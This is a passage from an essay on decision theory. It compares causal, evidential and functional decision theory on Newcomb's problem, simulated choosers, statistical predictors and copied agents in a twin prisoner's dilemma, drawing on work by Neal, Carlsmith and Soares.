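| Its algorithm's output | Takes one box | Cooperates, if the other agent is likely enough to run the same algorithm |

An agent that varies its innards reasons that if it had one-boxing circuitry, the predictor would have scanned that circuitry and filled the box. In the earlier population of 10,000, people disposed to one-box average $1,000,010 and those disposed to two-box average $990. The agent also smokes in the smoking lesion problem because, as a reply under Salamon's post explains, it treats its innards as independent of everything except their physical effects. A lesion that shaped the innards isn't one of those effects. In both problems the agent does what FDT recommends,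 without supposing that any mathematical fact is false.

It is harder to explain why the agent may treat its earlier internal state as open, since the predictor scanned that state yesterday and nothing the agent does today will change what it was. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, reports that Spohn regards the decision as made before the prediction, even if the person hasn't yet considered the question, because thinking about it only reveals a view she already held. Neal objects that this contradicts common sense, since people do reconsider their views and reach quite different conclusions.

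Spohn's graph doesn't require such a strong claim. A predictor who is right 99% of the time must have some way of telling where people's reconsidering will lead, so the earlier state only has to include whatever determines that. Someone could start out favouring two boxes, change her mind several times and finish with one, and the state of her brain yesterday could still have determined all of this.

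But that makes the state look even more settled. The agent doesn't know what the state is, but people in the smoking lesion problem don't know whether they have the lesion either, and they can't choose whether to have it. The natural reply is that her present reasoning is the working out of yesterday's state, not of a lesion. That difference is real and may be a good reason to treat the state as open, but it isn't a causal reason, since today's reasoning doesn't cause yesterday's state. All the arrows in the graph are physical, but the decision to vary this state and not the lesion rests on a relation that is hard to distinguish from logical dependence.

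Joe Carlsmith, adapting an idea of Gary Drescher's, describes how practice might make the state feel open. An agent practises Newcomb's problem with play money as often as she likes. She tries elaborate chains of reasoning, or reaches for one box and then grabs both at the last moment, and every time the contents match her choice. After a while, it seems to her that she can decide what will be in the box. Carlsmith notes that nobody could practise the smoking lesion problem this way. If half the population has the lesion, someone who was reborn a million times and never smoked couldn't be free of it every time unless her choices somehow controlled how common lesions are.

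The practice runs show a difference between the two correlations, but a two-boxer can explain the runs without assuming that the agent has any control over the past. The agent has learned only how closely the predictor tracks her, which the original problem already specified.

### Perhaps the chooser is the simulation

Neal argues that a predictor could be right almost every time only by simulating the agent. A person's choice can depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation, and the predictor couldn't learn that from patterns found in other people. It would have to measure her brain in great detail, simulate her thoughts and surroundings, and fill the box according to what the simulated person decides. Quantum mechanics forbids copying a physical state exactly without disturbing it, so Neal doesn't expect a perfect simulation, but he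 assumes for the sake of argument that it is very good.

He also assumes functionalism about consciousness, the view that having a mind is a matter of how a system works and not what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of a participant is itself a conscious person. Her thoughts are just like the participant's, so someone who is deliberating about the boxes can't tell which of the two she is. If she is the participant, choosing one box over two costs $1,000. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Suppose that she considers both equally likely, and that in either case she wants the participant to get the money. Then:

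U(one box) − U(two boxes) = ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT recommends taking one box because the simulation decides before the predictor fills the box, so its choice influences the contents in the ordinary causal way. Under the evidential formula, the advantage of taking one box is nearly $999,000. Neal explains that this is about twice $499,500 because two people face the decision, and each adds that amount by choosing one box.

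Taking one box can be better even if the two possibilities aren't equally likely. If s is her probability of being the simulation, one box is better whenever s × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − s) × $1,000, which is when s is more than 1 in 1,001. FDT has almost the same threshold for the probability that the predictor models her, because in both cases she weighs a chance of $1,000,000 against $1,000.

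The argument even seems to work when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent looking at two full boxes, and the agent now sees two full boxes. She could be the simulation, in which case leaving the thousand causes the participant to find a million. If that possibility is likely enough, CDT joins FDT in recommending that she leave it, although she seems to be looking at the money. (Neal finds that when a predictor combines several unreliable simulations, a participant may do best by choosing at random.)

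The argument depends on functionalism, while FDT doesn't. Neal says that if a simulation could lack experiences, a participant who had experiences would know she wasn't the simulation. He would then treat the prediction like one based on statistics and recommend taking both boxes. FDT requires only that the simulation compute her decision function, whether or not it is conscious. It would be odd if a causal decision theorist had to settle whether simulations are conscious before she could choose.

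She also has to care about the participant's payoff even if she is the simulation. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the simulated person decides. If that person cares only about her own future, the million is no use to her, so the agent should choose as if she were the participant, and CDT recommends both boxes again. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the two have nearly identical thoughts and she is never sure that she isn't the participant. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her own future. Carlsmith answers that decision theorists normally take an agent's goals as given, and that this kind of selfishness is consistent. He seems right, and FDT recommends one box even to an agent who doesn't care about her near-duplicate.

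A very accurate predictor also probably doesn't need a conscious simulation. Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, describes a predictor that couldn't foresee what picture a person would draw but could easily work out whether she would take one box. People can often prove what a program will return without running it. A predictor that reasoned this way about her decision procedure might almost never be wrong, and there would be no simulated person to wonder whether she was real. CDT would then recommend taking both boxes, while FDT would still recommend taking one. Neal may be right that only a full simulation could predict people who waver, but a predictor might not need one for the many people who don't.

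### Predictors that rely on statistics

Neal also describes in detail how someone could build a predictor today that is less accurate but still good enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. The predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts such as height, birthplace, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Whoever runs it first learns how people in each category choose by staging fake Newcomb problems and lying to the subjects about the predictor's past success. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the rest are in a category where 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in a person's category, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. By randomising some of its forecasts, it can be right about 77% of both.

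An experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992 suggests that this is plausible. They falsely told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took only one box. The researchers later found that a simple rule based on those answers would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly. That is probably an overestimate, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

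Even EDT recommends both boxes to a participant who knows her own category and the forecast for it, as with the predictor that goes by nationality, so Neal concentrates on participants who don't. In his main example, Norwegians and Italians settled a town, and their descendants differ in religion, diet, reading and family ties. A predictor is right about 80% of the townspeople. It might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and the participant doesn't know which. Neal argues that if she knew exactly how these facts linked her choice to the prediction, she would see she should take both boxes, just as a person should smoke in the smoking lesion problem. He thinks that since this is true of every possible link, she should take both boxes even without knowing which link is real.

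Arif Ahmed, who designed his bets on the past as a challenge to CDT, rejects this kind of argument. The participant's choice is evidence of what is in the box only until she learns about the link. Ahmed thinks she faces a different problem before and after, and may rationally choose differently. Neal finds it hard to accept what this implies about information. He imagines a version of the lesion problem where the lesion affects how people make decisions, not what they want, and where they can pay for a test that shows whether they have it. He thinks EDT would recommend paying for the test and then smoking regardless of the result, which he calls clearly irrational.

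More strangely, the evidential formula seems to imply that a participant should sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose that half of the town's opaque boxes are full and that she can find out beforehand, for free, whether hers is one of them. If she stays ignorant and takes one box, her expected payoff under the formula is $800,000. If she finds out, she will take both boxes whatever she learns, which gives $501,000 on average. So, provided that asking is no evidence about the box, EDT implies that she should not ask and should be willing to pay up to $299,000 to avoid hearing the answer. Ahmed can say that her ignorance is valuable to her, but the result is uncomfortable for EDT.

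Neal's other device is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It estimates how many people in Toronto would take one box, then fills every opaque box if most would and leaves every one empty if most wouldn't. A participant knows only that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and she considers the two equally likely. If she sees herself as a typical Torontonian, then taking one box is evidence that most people do:

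P(most take one box | she takes one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore recommends one box. But either everyone in Toronto finds $1 million or no one does, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. The "why aren't you rich?" objection to two-boxing fails in this case.

This is a clever answer to the taunt, but one-boxers can revive it by comparing cities. They can describe two cities of the same size, one where 80% of people take one box and one where 20% do. Across both cities, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers average $201,000. A two-boxer will reply that the first city is rich because of what most of its people do, which no single resident can change.

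FDT gives the same recommendation as Neal if people in the same city share only a climate, some genes or a bookshop. Its recommendation may differ if they share a way of deciding. Suppose 60% of Torontonians compute the same decision function as the participant, and the other 40% split evenly between one box and two. If the function returns "one box", 80% of people take one box and every box is full. If it returns "two boxes", only 20% take one box and every box is empty. FDT then recommends one box, even though the people the predictor observed had already chosen. Neal's scenarios don't rule out a shared way of deciding, and neither does his argument from the lesion, because a lesion doesn't make decisions.

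### Twins who can't influence each other

The case Carlsmith finds most convincing involves no predictor. Somebody copies an artificial agent on Monday. On Friday, the copies run in identical simulated rooms, too far apart for any signal to pass between them before both have chosen. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself, and each cares only about its own money. Both are deterministic and receive the same inputs. FDT recommends sending the million because one function determines both choices.

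None of the four approaches gives a selfish causal decision theorist a reason to send the money on Friday:

- Binding itself would have worked before the copying on Monday, because both copies would have inherited the commitment. By Friday, a commitment by one copy has no influence on the other.
- An agent that varies its present innards keeps the thousand, since they don't cause anything in the distant room. It could instead vary the original program on Monday, which did cause both choices, but then it needs a reason to go back that far and no further.
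- Uncertainty about which copy it is doesn't help. Whichever one it is, sending the million costs it $1,000 and benefits somebody else. If it cared about both copies equally, it would send the money, but it would have the same reason to send a million to any stranger it cared about that much.
- Neal regards the prisoner's dilemma as more like his impersonal problem, and recommends not cooperating. He is less sure about artificial agents. He says that the right choice for an AI in Newcomb's problem may differ from the right choice for a human, and that it is unclear whether identical programs in identical surroundings are two conscious beings or one.

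Carlsmith thinks keeping the thousand is crazy. If the agent writes a sentence on the whiteboard in its room, the same sentence appears on the whiteboard in the other room. The agent could not make the two boards differ even if someone offered it ten million dollars to do so. Carlsmith concludes that the agent in effect controls what its copy does, without causing it. He accepts that the copy controls the agent in the same sense, and that the agent even has a kind of control over the past. If someone had stored the Monday program where nobody could touch it, and ran it on Saturday with Friday's inputs, the program would make whatever choice the agent had made on Friday. He means that the agent decides what will always have been true of the Monday program, without changing anything about Monday.

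Carlsmith also objects to the numbers a causal decision theorist uses. If the agent is 99% sure that its copy will keep the thousand, the causal formula gives an expected $10,000 for sending the million and $11,000 for keeping the thousand. But an agent that sends the million will certainly receive a million, so he doesn't see why it should base its choice on the $10,000 figure. A causal decision theorist can answer that the formula is meant to compare what the agent's own acts add, not to forecast what agents who send the million will receive, and that sending the million adds $1,000 less than keeping the thousand.

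Carlsmith says the only possible outcomes are that both copies send the money or both keep it. A reader replied that a deterministic program with fixed inputs has only one possible outcome. If both copies in fact keep the thousand, then "if this one had sent the money, so would the other" and "if this one had sent the money, the other would still have kept the thousand" both have an impossible "if" part. The twin case therefore makes FDT's advice look very attractive without solving its problem with such conditionals, which are called counterpossibles.

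### Which "you" is choosing?

Soares agrees that the copies should cooperate, but he thinks the impression of magic comes from assuming that "you" refers to a single body. He says that if two physical copies have had exactly the same experiences, there is no further fact about which one is you. In his view, you are the pattern, which exists in both places, so when you raise your hand, both bodies raise a hand without either causing the other to move. The copies become different people only when they begin to see different things.

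Soares distinguishes this from sharing a decision algorithm, which requires much less similarity. Suppose he and Carlsmith play a game from opposite sides of a room, and each does best by matching the other's choice. They do the same short calculation and make the same move. Soares wouldn't say that either controls the other, only that the calculation governs both. If they had to draw matching pictures to make a child laugh, they would probably fail, because the task would involve everything that makes them different. On his view, he doesn't personally control the past in Newcomb's problem. The predictor looked at an instance of his decision algorithm, and the algorithm controls what comes after each of its instances.

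Carlsmith found this coherent, but said it would probably still feel like magic to him, because he identifies with his whole self. He also asked whether Soares controls what the algorithm returns. Soares replied that, in his case, the algorithm controls him. But he granted that someone who is still torn between theories puts much more of their own personality into the decision, which makes the person and the algorithm harder to separate.

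Soares's view could let a causal decision theorist cooperate with an exact copy. If the agent is the pattern and not one of the machines, its act includes what happens in both rooms, and each machine sends a million dollars by ordinary physical means, with no need for influence to travel between them. But the physical facts don't determine whether to count this as one agent acting in two places or two agents acting alike. Someone who counts one agent will vary both machines together when considering a choice, as FDT does, rather than only one, as someone who counts two would.

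That choice is harder to avoid in another of Carlsmith's versions, where one copy wears a blue hat, the other wears a red one, and each knows which it is. They have seen different things, so by Soares's account they are two people, although the colour of a hat needn't affect how they decide about the money. Soares would say that their shared algorithm governs both and that neither controls the other. The copy in the blue hat can agree and still wonder whether to choose as the algorithm, which gets a million dollars in each room by cooperating, or as the wearer of the blue hat, whose own cooperation can only cost it $1,000.
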